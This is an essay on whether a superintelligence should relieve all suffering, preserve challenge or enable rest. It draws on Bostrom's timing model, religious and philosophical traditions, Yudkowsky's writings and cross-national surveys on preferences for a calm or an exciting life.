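In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the harm of delay against the danger of building superintelligence at all. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 620 million over ten years, roughly a hundred times the malaria figure. A superintelligence that could cure every disease and reverse ageing might save most of them.

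Bostrom's simplest model considers only people now alive. In it, they have 40 years left on average, and superintelligent medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence now would kill everyone with probability x, launching still raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. Because the launch could also be delayed, Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk over time. In most of his cases the best delay is a few years at most.

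Bostrom is weighing delay for the sake of safety. The sick have a reason to want that delay, because a safer machine is less likely to kill them, but delay for the sake of challenge gives them no such benefit. In his formula, waiting helps only if the risk starts high enough and safety work reduces it fast enough. If the risk is zero, as it would be with the benevolent and reliable machine that writers who favor restraint imagine, the best delay is zero too. A ten-year wait would then cut the average person's expected remaining life from 1,400 years to about 1,100.

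That figure overstates the loss. Bostrom assumes that one person in forty dies each year, so about 22% of people would die during the wait. His own count of 170,000 deaths a day implies closer to 8%. The average loss would then be about a hundred years, which is still more than anyone has gained from a career in research.

A delay for the sake of challenge would be hardest on people who are old, sick, poor or miserable. Bostrom argues that they should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. Healthy young people have less reason to hurry. Giving extra weight to the interests of the worst-off, as many public policies do, shortens the best delay further.

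Bostrom is describing people's interests, and he notes that their wishes can differ from these. A grandmother may want a later, safer launch for her grandchild's sake, and a young man may want an earlier one for his parents' sake. Bostrom guesses that such concerns roughly cancel out. They would probably cancel out less evenly if the delay were meant to preserve challenge. It is much easier to imagine a grandmother giving up years to keep her grandchild safe than to let a stranger work on an interesting problem.

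One finding he cites complicates the forecast that people would choose relief. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. Relatives and others who answered on the patients' behalf consistently underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time. These patients wanted to live more than they wanted to feel well, which counts strongly against deadly delays but suggests that ending discomfort mattered less to them than an observer might think.

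In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favoring haste, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His objection concerns the danger of extinction, which does not arise in the thought experiment of a safe machine. When Bostrom posted the paper online, he stressed that it leaves out other important factors, and that anyone who wants to know which timeline would be best overall has to consider them.

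### Who pays for whose growth

Theologians have argued about restraint for far longer than AI researchers, because they have to explain why a good and all-powerful God lets people suffer. John Hick, a British philosopher of religion, answered that the world is a place of "soul-making", where people start out immature and acquire courage and compassion by facing difficulties that matter. If nobody could be harmed, nobody would need courage. This is close to the argument for challenge, with God as the powerful benefactor.

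Other Christian philosophers thought that such an answer could justify too much. Marilyn McCord Adams wrote about horrendous evils, sufferings so bad that they give the sufferer reason to doubt whether their life is worth having. She held that even if such evils serve some good of the world as a whole, God must also make each victim's life a great good to that victim. Eleonore Stump likewise requires that suffering mainly benefit the sufferer and, where people have not chosen it, that it spare them some greater harm.

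A machine that let malaria continue would fail this test badly, because most of those who died would be children under five, while most of the growth would go to researchers. All three thinkers believed in a life after death, where a dead child might still grow or find comfort, but the machine's choice can't be defended that way. Hick relied on this defense because he saw that many lives end before any soul-making has happened.

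The distinction between harming people and failing to help them is most persuasive when helping is difficult or requires sacrifice. It is therefore a weaker defense of the machine, which does not give anyone malaria but could cure it with almost no effort. The same defense of God did not satisfy Adams or Stump, although the God of these arguments also only permits much of the suffering in question.

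Some proposals for preserving challenge are acceptable for one person but not for another. A commenter on Soares's post suggested a "soft cap" AI, which would improve everyone's life a good deal but leave people room to improve their own lives and other people's by using their brains. Leaving someone room to improve her own life can be good for her, but leaving her room to improve her neighbor's life requires the neighbor's life to stay worse than it could be.

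Those who favor challenge can reply that people choose many of their burdens and are often the ones who grow from them. A climber takes her own risks, and a widower may want to live through his grief even if a machine could take it away. Pearce's proposal allows both, because he objects only to involuntary suffering. Within limits, a machine can also withhold help for someone's own good without asking first. A tutor who won't tell a pupil the answer is making her work for her own benefit, and he can help her a minute later if she gets stuck.

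This reply protects most of what Yudkowsky and Soares want to keep, including games, hard crafts and the freedom to turn down help. It applies much less to disease, because small children can't agree to go without treatment, and even an adult who refuses treatment for a mosquito-borne parasite may pass it to his neighbors.

People might also consent to a general rule that allows some harm. Most people accept roads that kill some of their users, because nearly everyone gains from being able to travel. They might likewise accept a world in which a machine leaves real dangers alone, if it gave everyone a more meaningful life. This bargain is fair only if the people who run the risks also get the benefits. With malaria they mostly don't, since 95% of the deaths happen in one region, and parents there would know in advance that the bargain was a bad one for their children.

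The remaining option is to infer consent from what the sick person would think after enough reflection. She might come to be glad of the illness and of how it changed her, as some survivors say they are. But people who die of a disease cannot look back on it, so asking survivors makes illness look better than it is. A survivor's gladness is also not permission, since she could value the patience she learned in hospital and still truthfully say that she would never have agreed to the illness. If her benefactor defended himself by predicting what she would think after fifty years of growth, she could reasonably ask why he had not asked her.

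Relief can also harm people who have not agreed to it. The malaria researchers would lose the main work of their lives overnight, without being consulted. Their loss is clearly smaller than the harm malaria does, but where the needs are milder, the two harms can be close in size. In the case of the woman who wants to nurse her dying father herself, he might prefer her clumsy help to a machine's skill, and then any extra discomfort is his own choice. If he would rather have the machine, keeping it from him would make him suffer for something she wants. According to the relief forecast, she would let him have it once she knew what his nights were like.

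## The case for rest, and the charge of projection

Suppose the woman lets the machine nurse her father, and her evenings are free again. Writers who think people want challenge would expect her to take up something hard before long, perhaps the cello. But several old traditions hold that she might do just as well to sit in the garden, and some even say that the purpose of work is to make such rest possible.

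Wanting rest in this sense is easy to confuse with being tired. Suppose the machine has also abolished fatigue. A weekend that people valued only as recovery would then be pointless, but someone who still wanted the quiet evening would want rest for itself. The rest forecast is that many people would want rest for itself after idealized reflection, because they would know more about how briefly success pleases people and because a good many of them already wish they were calmer.

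### Busy for the sake of leisure

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle looks for something people want for its own sake, because whatever they want only as a means cannot be the goal of human life. He says that we are busy so that we can have leisure, just as we make war so that we can live in peace, because practical work always aims at something beyond itself. A general, for example, fights for what victory will bring. Contemplation, by which he means something like dwelling on truths one already understands, brings about nothing further, and he counts that in its favor. He also expects people who have knowledge to pass their time more pleasantly than people who are still looking for it. If he was right, the mathematicians who grieved over OpenAI's proofs had lost the search for proofs, which is less pleasant than understanding them.

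Part of the appeal of Aristotle's leisure comes from his distinction between activities that are complete only when they reach their end, like building a temple, and activities that are complete at any moment, like seeing. He thought pleasure was of the second kind. Contemplation never runs out, and it doesn't need an unsolved problem to keep it going. So Yudkowsky's argument about the player staring at "YOU WIN" forever supports Aristotle's leisure about as well as it supports challenge.

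This leisure is strenuous by most people's standards. Aristotle says happiness is an activity, since otherwise a man could have it while sleeping all his life like a plant. He also says nobody would choose to keep a child's mind for life, however much he enjoyed what children enjoy. He treats amusement as mere recovery, which people need because they can't work without a break. His leisure mainly requires freedom from necessary work, which free men in his city had partly because slaves did that work. He wrote in the *Politics* that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. On his view, a machine that could do the necessary work should presumably do it, and he gives no reason for it to leave any undone.

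### An end to disturbance

In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, the Greek philosopher Epicurus described the pleasure he recommended as freedom from bodily pain and mental disturbance. He held that once the pain of want has gone, pleasure can vary but cannot grow, so someone with enough to eat and no fear of death already has as much pleasure as anyone can have. On this view, wishing for relief is nearly the same as wishing for rest, because calm is what remains when pain stops. Epicurus applied the same idea to research, saying that people with no fears about the heavens or death would not need natural science. Bradford thinks a discovery is valuable partly because it was hard to make, but Epicurus would have seen no value in the difficulty.

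Even so, Epicurus thought calm took effort. He told Menoeceus to practice his teachings day and night, and his school studied physics because its members thought people who don't understand thunder will go on fearing the gods. A machine could more easily make thunder harmless than make people stop being afraid.

In the discourse that Buddhist tradition regards as the Buddha's first sermon, craving gives rise to suffering, and suffering ends when craving ends. Getting what you crave doesn't help for long, because another craving follows. If this is right, a machine that cured every disease would leave the deepest source of suffering untouched, and so would a machine that kept everyone supplied with interesting problems, because both would give people things they want without ending the craving.

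Many readers find the goal of a peaceful state beyond joy and suffering unappealing. *In What Sense Is Life Suffering?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents their objection that such a state sounds like "an endless gray mist of bare okayness", and that even someone with a bad life might prefer the heroism of high highs and low lows. But many Buddhists claim to reach jhana, a state of deep absorption in meditation that they describe as better than sex or heroin. Their reports are some evidence that people who haven't tried such calm underrate it, but weak evidence about people in general, because those reporting it chose to meditate and kept at it long enough to reach jhana. Jhana is also not nirvana, and the old Buddhist discourses warn monks against settling for it.

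The route is demanding. Right effort is part of the Buddha's eightfold path, and monks of the Theravada school, the main form of Buddhism in Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia, keep 227 rules. Mahayana Buddhists, who are most numerous in East Asia, admire the bodhisattva, who vows to work for the liberation of all beings rather than only to end his own suffering. That ideal is at least as close to the relief forecast as to the rest forecast.

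### Stopping before the work is done

Abraham Joshua Heschel, a rabbi and theologian, argued in *The Sabbath* (1951) that the weekdays exist for the sake of the Sabbath. The ancient Jewish philosopher Philo had defended the day to outsiders as a pause that lets people go back to work stronger, but Heschel thought this was Aristotle's view of relaxation and not the Bible's. On six days people try to master things, he wrote, and on the seventh they turn to holiness in time. He cites an old rabbinic saying that one should rest on the Sabbath as if all one's work were done. Because the work never is done, the day doesn't depend on a machine finishing it, and a family could keep the Sabbath whether or not the world still had problems.

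Two features of the Sabbath complicate its use in this debate. The commandment covers servants and animals as well as the head of the household, so a whole community rests together. A machine could give each person a free Saturday without creating that shared rest. Jewish law also requires people to break the Sabbath to save a life, so the rabbis had already faced a version of the conflict between rest and relief, and they chose relief where lives were at stake.

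The *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese Daoist classic, has a chapter on perfect happiness that scholars mostly attribute to Zhuangzi's later followers. The writer says that people who chase wealth wear themselves out piling up more than they can use. He concludes that true happiness lies in *wu wei*, often translated as non-action, and admits that ordinary people think it bitter. Elsewhere in the book, a carpenter passes up a huge old tree because its timber is useless, and the tree has lived so long for the same reason.

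But *wu wei* can also mean acting without strain. The book's most famous example is a cook who carves oxen so smoothly, by following the gaps between the joints, that he hasn't had to sharpen his knife in nineteen years. This took him years of practice, and he still slows down at difficult places, so someone who loves challenge could cite him as an example. But he no longer strains, and if difficulty gives an achievement its value, his best work would be worth less than his clumsy early attempts. Most people who watched him would value his best work more, which supports the critics of Bradford's view who rate the effortless pianist as highly as the struggling one.

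The philosopher Bertrand Russell made a political case for rest in *In Praise of Idleness* (1932). He proposed a four-hour working day, which he thought modern methods of production had made possible. He suspected that rich people had long preached the dignity of labor to the poor while avoiding it themselves. But he hoped people would use their leisure actively, with everyone who had scientific curiosity free to indulge it and painters able to paint without starving. He blamed the popularity of passive amusements, such as the cinema, on exhaustion from work.

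None of this shows that the cultures concerned preferred rest. The Greeks who listened to Aristotle also held the Olympic Games, and Confucians complained that Daoists neglected their duties to family and state. A small number of literate people wrote these texts, and most of them had more leisure than their neighbors. The Sabbath is a commandment, which suggests that some people would otherwise have kept working, since lawgivers don't usually need to command what everybody would do anyway.

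The texts are better evidence for the narrower claim that long reflection sometimes ends in a preference for rest. Writers like Epicurus thought for decades about how to live, often in argument with rivals who prized striving, and still concluded that striving was for the sake of something quieter. Anyone who predicts that all of humanity would converge on challenge has to explain why these writers would change their minds.

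### Two opinions of Nirvana

Yudkowsky considered such a future in "High Challenge" and rejected it. He said that valuable processes should continue, then asked why the process shouldn't be one of passive experience, "like the Buddhist Heaven". He doubted that anyone could build a purely passive mind, since even someone lying effortlessly on a bed has thoughts, and thoughts come from brain areas that evolved to solve problems. But he based his answer on preference, saying he "wouldn't actually prefer to be a passive experiencer". He suspected that Nirvana sounds like good news when someone first hears of it.

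A reader, apparently the writer Kaj Sotala, disagreed in the comments about Nirvana and about wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's pleasure centers directly. Someone objected that a person turned into pure pleasure would never want it to stop, but most people wouldn't object either once a surgeon had replaced their brains with jelly. On this view, a wireheaded brain no longer works. Someone replied by asking what it was supposed to work for, and said it would still be having experiences. Other readers had a milder version of this argument over *World of Warcraft*. One asked how players would later feel about what they might have achieved in real life. Another called him a puritan and said that he rather enjoyed occasional idleness.

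Neither side had an argument that should have moved the other. Yudkowsky knew that natural selection had built him to do things, but said this did not justify wanting to. That left his own preference, which is a good reason for him but tells us little about the reader who found the prospect attractive.

The exchange also mixed up things that the traditions keep apart. Wireheading gives people pleasure, whereas the Buddha's path is supposed to end the craving for it. Aristotle would have rejected a life of passive experience as firmly as Yudkowsky did, and for a similar reason. So the objection in "High Challenge" is strong against a life of stimulated bliss, but it hardly applies to a Friday evening with candles on the table, or to an old man content to watch his grandchildren play.

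Some people on the same forum did want the bliss. *Welcome to Heaven*, a post on LessWrong, proposes that a friendly AI should keep everyone in permanent enjoyment until the universe ends. People who would rather have an environment to play in would not get one, because it would use resources that could sustain more blissful creatures, and the AI could alter their preferences until they wanted the bliss too. This goes well beyond the forecast that people would choose rest. Changing people's preferences to fit the plan makes it pointless to ask what they would have wanted on reflection.

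### The charge

The most common complaint against the challenge forecast is that writers who predict humanity would ask for restraint are describing themselves. This charge of projection is most plausible against Yudkowsky, because he supplied much of the evidence for it. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he called himself strongly individualistic and explained that the most painful memories of his life were of other people who thought they knew better than he did and "tried to do things on my behalf". In the same paragraph, he pictured a superintelligence that sets up better rules and then gets out of the way.

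Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast that people would be grateful for hard problems closely matches his own biography and temperament. The science journalist John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, describes him as a man who never attended college and is "no one's follower". Someone who taught himself most of what he knows, and enjoyed it, might well expect other people to feel the same way.

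The charge of projection extends to the others who make the forecast. They are few, and some are close colleagues. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares later led it, and the two have written a book together. The philosophers who have defended difficulty and games earn their living by working on hard questions they chose. People in such jobs are probably more likely than a night-shift cleaner to think of work as a source of meaning. This is a guess from their occupations, since nobody seems to have measured how their tastes compare with other people's. The readers who defended idleness and Nirvana belonged to the same online community, so that community can't have been very uniform.

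Yudkowsky's own views had also shifted. In the 2004 essay, he says he used to be the kind of libertarian who ruled out "even the smallest nonconsensual touch" of one person's life by another's. After learning more and thinking longer, he was no longer sure. He still disliked interference, but he had come to think that much of human nature, including good parts, would disappear without it. This suggests that he could revise his opinions against his temperament, though it doesn't rule out projection.

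### Charging the procedure

Yudkowsky answered that his tastes don't matter because he would not put them into the AI. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he says that responsible programmers would not write an AI that values a list of things they happen to think good, such as socialism, libertarianism or making people happy. The same rule barred him from programming in his own picture of a superintelligence that steps back, so if humanity, on reflection, wants to lie in hammocks, the AI should help.

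Yudkowsky had given reasons for this in 2004. He wrote that rules for a pleasant world should stay out of the original design because they are guesses, and because it is harder to remove such a rule later than to add one. He also argued that programmers are ordinary people who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. To test the principle, he imagined that al-Qaeda terrorists were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared ruining the future. He would advise them not to trust their present selves and to extrapolate the wishes of the whole world instead. They would give an atheist like him the same advice, so he felt bound to follow it. The same test applies to programmers who prefer challenge and those who prefer rest. Each group would be alarmed to see the other's preference built in, but both could accept a design that included neither.

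A commenter on the 2008 post, apparently the economist Robin Hanson, thought that this only moved the problem. Someone can love Suzy, or love whichever woman a panel of judges selects, but "even very meta loves are loves". The commenter argued that Yudkowsky's wish for a machine that cared about the result of a certain process was still his own wish for the world, and that many people would not welcome it. Yudkowsky replied that someone who splits a pie into three equal shares reveals that he values fairness, but is not on the same level as someone who seizes the whole pie.

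Yudkowsky's reply succeeds against the plain charge that he meant to impose a life of effort on everyone. Letting everyone's wishes count is itself a choice, as he had admitted in 2004 when he wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", but it does not favor challenge over rest. The programmers could still bias the result through their choice of how to idealize people, though that would be a much subtler kind of projection than putting their hobbies into the code.

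### Charging the forecast

The reply does not support Yudkowsky's prediction that humanity, once the machine had asked it, would choose restraint, with emergency first aid but otherwise the freedom to do its own work. Leaving the prediction out of the machine keeps it from doing any harm but does not make it more likely to be true. A pollster can run an honest poll and still be wrong about how it will come out, and Yudkowsky's memories of unwanted help may have shaped his prediction.

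To his credit, Yudkowsky never claimed much for this idea, which he introduced with "My guess is". He thought speculating about what extrapolated humanity would want was so enjoyable, and so useless, that he made members of his mailing list donate $10 to argue about the outcome for 48 hours, or $1,000 for a free pass until the Singularity, his term for the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence. On the related question of whether most people wish they were better people, he gave his intuition and labeled it "worthless reasoning". He expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. A guess about how eight billion people feel about hardship is surely no more reliable than such a list.

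The charge of projection doesn't apply to his other reason for restraint, that a machine should leave options open where it can't predict people's wishes. Someone who prefers rest could accept that reason, but it isn't a prediction of what humanity would choose.

Critics who raise the projection charge are often open to it themselves. Someone who says that the poor would choose relief, or that Buddhists would choose rest, is usually guessing on behalf of people they haven't asked. Yudkowsky noticed a similar habit in people who had no objection of their own to his plan but objected on behalf of Dennis, an imaginary villain who thought he should own the world. The charge applies to the traditions too. Aristotle, a philosopher, ranked contemplation, his own pursuit, above every other activity. He even held that when people disagree about what is pleasant, the things that seem pleasant to the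 good man really are so. That rule lets anyone who thinks he knows what good men are like dismiss other people's views of what is pleasant.

### What a forecaster's taste can prove

If everyone projects, the charge of projection can't show that any particular forecast is false, because where a belief comes from doesn't determine whether it is true. A man who grew up by the sea and loves it may predict that most people would enjoy a week at the beach, and he would probably be right.

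His love of the sea does affect how much his prediction should persuade anyone else. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a person who loves challenge would predict that humanity wants it, whether or not humanity does. Then his prediction is no evidence either way. Now suppose that a person who loves quiet would have a 40% chance of making the same prediction if it were true and a 10% chance if it were false. Hearing it from her should multiply the odds that it is true by four. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a forecast is stronger evidence when it goes against the forecaster's taste.

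The Athenians seem to have reasoned this way about Eudoxus, a mathematician who argued that pleasure is the highest good because all creatures aim at it. Aristotle reports that people believed him more for his character than for his arguments. He was remarkably self-controlled, so nobody suspected him of defending pleasure because he was fond of it. Aristotle examined the argument on its merits and found that it showed pleasure to be one good among others, not the highest.

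By that standard, a prediction of restraint would be more convincing from someone who would hate restraint. Some writers who love challenge have come close to the reverse by favoring relief. Yudkowsky, for example, loves hard problems but still puts ending cancer ahead of the fun of working on it. This is part of why his concession on grave illness is more convincing than his forecast about the rest of life.

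The forecaster's own wishes are some evidence, since he belongs to the species he is making predictions about. But one person is a very small sample, and asking his friends adds less than it seems to if they became friends partly because they like the same things. Better evidence would come from people whose lives and tastes differ from his. Surveys in many countries have asked whether people would rather have a calm life or an exciting one. The answers describe what people want now, not what they would want on reflection, but they at least don't depend on what a few writers enjoy.

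## What people in different countries say and do

In 2020, the American polling company Gallup used its yearly World Poll to ask people in 116 countries and territories whether they would rather live an exciting life or a calm life. Crabtree and Lai, in *The World Prefers a Calm Life to an Exciting Life*, report that 72% chose the calm life and 16% the exciting one. According to Free Malaysia Today's *More prefer a calm, serene life over an exciting one* (2021), another 10% wanted both. Gallup interviewed 121,207 people in all, about 1,000 or more in each country.

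In 114 of the 116 places, people preferred a calm life to an exciting one by at least 15 percentage points, and in most of them by more than 50. In Georgia, more people wanted excitement, and in Vietnam neither answer clearly led. These answers count against the view that humanity would ask for adventure. They are only an indirect test of whether it would choose challenge, because a calm life can still contain hard problems.

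### Where people want calm

Crabtree and Lai report the answers by region, weighting each country by population. The last column of the table leaves out people who chose neither life.

| Region | Calm | Exciting | Both | Calm, among those who picked one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 85% | 10% | 3% | 89% |
| Latin America | 82% | 15% | 3% | 85% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 77% | 15% | 7% | 84% |
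| United States and Canada | 75% | 22% | 3% | 77% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 73% | 22% | 5% | 77% |
| Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia | 73% | 23% | 4% | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 71% | 21% | 8% | 77% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 70% | 18% | 12% | 80% |
| Western Europe | 68% | 24% | 7% | 74% |
| Southeast Asia | 68% | 21% | 9% | 76% |
| South Asia | 56% | 16% | 24% | 78% |

These answers give some support to the charge that writers who expect people to want challenge are projecting their own preferences. Most of those writers live or lived in North America or Western Europe, and more than twice as many people chose excitement there as in East Asia. But even in Western Europe, where excitement was most popular, nearly three people chose calm for every one who chose excitement. If these writers are projecting a love of excitement, most of their neighbors don't share it.

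The share choosing calm was unusually low in South Asia, at 56%, mostly because a quarter of respondents there asked for both. Among those who picked one life, South Asians chose calm about as often as Americans and Canadians.

Accounts of the same poll seem to disagree about who wants calm most. World Happiness Report's *Insights from the First Global Survey of Balance and Harmony* ranks individual countries, and most of its top ten are African, with about 94% of people wanting calm in both Cameroon and Congo Brazzaville. It finds no particular link between wanting calm and the East. Yet *Mental Balance in 116 Nations* (Joshanloo, 2022) ranks East Asia and Latin America first, as does Gallup's table.

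Both rankings can be right, because Gallup's regional figures are weighted by population, while a list of countries counts Nigeria and Gabon equally. Nigeria, South Africa and Ghana have roughly a quarter of sub-Saharan Africa's people, and all three were among the ten countries least drawn to calm, at between 51% and 53%, which lowers the region's figure to 70%. East Asia's figure mostly reflects China's. The World Happiness Report's worldwide totals, 74% for calm and 17% for excitement, also differ slightly from Gallup's, probably because the answers were weighted differently.

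### Poverty and age

The World Happiness Report chapter found that the countries most drawn to calm tend to be poor. A country's income per person had a correlation of −0.21 with the share of its people who prefer calm and 0.37 with the share who prefer excitement. The chapter suggests that people in rich countries may feel safe enough to look for excitement, while people in poor countries may see calm as a haven, especially since they are less likely to experience it.

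If people want calm because their lives are precarious, they might want something else once a machine had made them safe, and today's majority for calm would then be weak evidence for forecasting what they would choose on reflection. But Joshanloo, using the same poll, found a correlation of only −0.15 between national wealth and the wish for calm, too weak to distinguish from chance. He used the logarithm of income, which shrinks the differences among rich countries, and this may partly explain why his correlation is weaker than the other estimate of −0.21. Even a correlation of −0.21 would explain only about 4% of the variation between countries.

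The link between wealth and excitement is stronger, so the World Happiness Report's explanation is probably partly true. But it can't be the main explanation, because people in Western Europe and North America are already much safer than most people in history, and at least two-thirds of them still choose calm.

Joshanloo also found that people were slightly more likely to prefer calm in countries with more worry, sadness, stress and anger, and in countries where more people felt treated unjustly. For some respondents, a calm life may have meant one with less trouble, which is closer to relief than to rest. But the correlations are weak, and he concludes that researchers still know little about why a preference for calm is more common in some countries than in others.

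Age makes a large difference too. Lomas and Crabtree report in *Calmness Linked to Higher Wellbeing in Older People* that 64% of people under 35 preferred a calm life, against 86% of those aged 50 and over. That 22-point gap is wider than the one between East Asia and Western Europe, but narrower than the one between East Asia and South Asia. The gap between the sexes is small by comparison, with 75% of women and 70% of men choosing calm.

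The age gap may not show how people's preferences would change over the extra fifty years of growing up in Yudkowsky's model of extrapolation. A 25-year-old who wants excitement now may well want calm at 75, but a survey from a single year can't separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations. Older people also tire more easily, and a machine that ended ageing would remove that reason for wanting a quiet life. The preference for calm was no stronger in countries with more old people.

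### One question, asked once

The poll's result depends on a single question, and its designers already knew how much the wording mattered. Lomas, Ishikawa and colleagues (2022), in *Balance and harmony in the Gallup World Poll*, report that scholars met in Kyoto in 2019 to choose topics that Western research on well-being had neglected, and calm was one of their priorities. They first drafted a question asking whether people would rather feel "contentment or excitement" most days. Interviewers tried it on about ten people in each of seven countries. In some languages, people understood "excitement" as sexual. All the respondents in Ethiopia chose excitement, and nearly half of those in Tunisia couldn't answer at all. Gallup then suggested asking people to choose between an exciting life and a calm one.

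The interviews began in March 2020, as the pandemic was spreading, and Crabtree and Lai warn that a calm life may have seemed unusually attractive that year. They hoped later polls would show how much difference this made, but the team dropped the question in 2021 because it didn't fit a new format in which people answered "always", "often", "rarely" or "never". Nobody had asked it worldwide before 2020 either, so there are no pre-pandemic results to compare. Joshanloo mentions a global study in which average life satisfaction barely changed in 2020, which is mildly reassuring.

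The people who wrote the question wanted to give calm more attention, and several contributors to the World Happiness Report chapter say that traditions such as Taoism have greatly influenced them. But the answers didn't simply match their preferences. People in the East were less likely than people in the West to feel that their lives were in balance or at peace.

The bigger difficulty is that neither life in the question matches one of the three forecasts. An exciting life of parties and travel might take hardly any effort, while a calm life might take a great deal. Tasmin Chu, the young mathematician, mourned the quiet years she had expected to spend on her problem, years that would also have been hard. So the majority for calm counts strongly against a forecast that people want thrills, but much less against a forecast that they want something difficult to do in peace.

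Antonella Delle Fave and colleagues asked people in 12 countries to define happiness in their own words for *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations* (2016). Among definitions that concerned a person's state of mind, people in every country but Croatia mentioned harmony most often. Norway was the only country where more than a tenth mentioned mastery. In New Zealand, the United States, Croatia and Norway, a noticeable number described happiness as having no negative feelings, which is close to the relief forecast. These answers fit the Gallup result, though a person's definition of happiness may leave out other things they want.

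The psychologist Jeanne Tsai's research on the emotions people would ideally like to feel seems to point the other way. As Lomas and colleagues summarize her work, Western cultures put more emphasis on excitement and Eastern cultures on calm. The two findings are compatible, because Americans can value excitement more than Chinese people do while most of them still prefer calm. The World Happiness Report also points out that most studies in this area have used only college students, and young people chose calm least often in the Gallup poll.

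### Happy, meaningful or interesting

Questions about other kinds of life provide better evidence that people would choose challenge. Psychologist Shigehiro Oishi and his colleagues asked people in nine countries to choose between a happy life, a meaningful life and a psychologically rich life. Scientific American's *In Defense of the Psychologically Rich Life* describes a happy life as stable and pleasant, a meaningful life as one of purpose, service and sacrifice, and a psychologically rich life as one full of new, surprising and complicated experiences. Some of those experiences are neither pleasant nor meaningful, but such a life is rarely boring.

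Depending on the country, between 49.7% and 69.9% of people chose the happy life, and between 14.2% and 38.5% chose the meaningful one. The share who chose the rich life ranged from 6.7% in Singapore to 16.8% in Germany. So between 30% and 50% of people in each country passed up the happy life for one that would involve more trouble. This is probably a better measure of how many people are drawn to challenge than Gallup's 16%.

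Whether people choose a meaningful or a rich life is only a rough guide to whether they want challenge. Someone who chooses a meaningful life may be thinking of raising children or serving God, and would not necessarily want obstacles for their own sake. A rich life is also not the same as a hard one. In *A psychologically rich life* (2021), Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate describe it as a life with a variety of interesting experiences that change a person's perspective. A year living abroad might qualify, and so might a strange illness, but forty years spent perfecting one craft might not.

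Oishi's team also asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they most regretted and how undoing it would have made their lives better. About 28% of the Americans said their lives would have been psychologically richer. One American regretted not going to a four-year college and missing out on interesting experiences. Among the Koreans, 35% said richer, 37.4% said more meaningful and only 27.6% said happier.

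This bears on the claim that people who chose a life of ease would come to regret it. Looking ahead, about half or more of the people in each of the nine countries wanted happiness most, though nearly three-quarters of the Koreans thought their worst mistake had cost them something other than happiness. Perhaps people choosing a life underrate what they will later miss. But the two questions also differ in scope, since a regret concerns one event and not a whole life. People regretted missing experiences they would have liked, and nothing suggests that they wished someone had made their lives harder.

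*Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) cites work by Oishi and Ed Diener in which people in the happiest societies reported less meaning in life than people in moderately happy ones (a correlation of −0.33). A defender of restraint could take this as a warning about comfort, but the correlation can't show that comfort reduces meaning or that hardship restores it, because happy and less happy countries differ in many other ways, including religion.

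### Three quarters of a good thing

In *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?* (2018), Matthew Hornsey, Paul Bain and colleagues asked 2,392 people in nine countries, and then 6,239 people in 27, to imagine that they could choose their own level of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem, intelligence and length of life. This is closer to what a superintelligence might offer than the questions in most surveys, which are about lives people could roughly imagine having.

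Writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Hornsey describes people's answers about their ideal lives as surprisingly modest. On average, people wanted to live to 90. Even with a magic pill that guaranteed eternal youth, the median answer was 120. The median ideal IQ was about 130, which is clever but well short of genius. When asked how much happiness, health or freedom they wanted, from none to 100%, people typically chose 70% to 80%. The answers were lower still in countries with Buddhist and Confucian traditions.

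These numbers are hard to reconcile with some arguments for relief. Bostrom calculated that superintelligent medicine might give the average person 1,400 years of life, and treated nearly all of it as a gain. The median respondent in Hornsey's survey, offered endless youth, would choose to live 120 years. Pearce hoped to end bad experiences for everyone, but Hornsey thinks his respondents would accept some bad along with the good, because they see a perfect life as a blend of "light and dark".

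It is hard to know how literally to take these survey answers. People often avoid the ends of a scale, and most have never met anyone who was completely healthy or completely free, so someone who rates their ideal health at 75% probably doesn't want to keep a particular illness. An ideal lifespan of 120 years may likewise reflect what sounds like a very long life today, and a healthy person of 119 might want to go on living. Hornsey offers another possibility, that people sense that too much of a good thing can harm them. If so, they would presumably ask for more when a machine could prevent the harm.

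Even so, people who would limit a good thing in their own lives are not asking a benefactor to limit it for others. The researchers also asked about ideals for society and found no differences between cultures, although cultures had differed in how much of a good thing people wanted for themselves. People may agree more easily about what everyone should have than about how perfect their own lives should be.

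### What people want AI to do

Surveys about AI usually concern much less powerful machines than the one in this debate, but they cover particular tasks. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults in 2025, around two-thirds thought AI should play some part in developing new medicines. Most thought it should play no part in judging whether two people could fall in love or in advising people about their faith. About half expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and far fewer expected it to make them better.

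That resembles the distinction between problems people tackle for the solution and problems they want to work through themselves. Few respondents seemed to think that curing the sick should be left to humans because it is satisfying. Their worry about creative thinking is some evidence that they value the effort as well as the results, although people can value a skill and still be glad not to have to use it.

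Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford (2025) asked 1,500 American workers about tasks in their own jobs. In 46% of cases, the workers welcomed an AI agent taking over the task, most often because it would free their time for more valuable work. Workers in the arts and media were much less willing. Here the same people want both relief and challenge. An accountant might be happy to stop entering receipts and want the time for her clients' harder problems. But people who already have jobs may find it natural to think of spare time as time for better work, and the survey didn't ask whether they would rather work less.

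Both surveys are American, and neither described a machine that could do everything. A worldwide survey on whether such a machine should leave some problems alone would be more useful, but none seems to exist.

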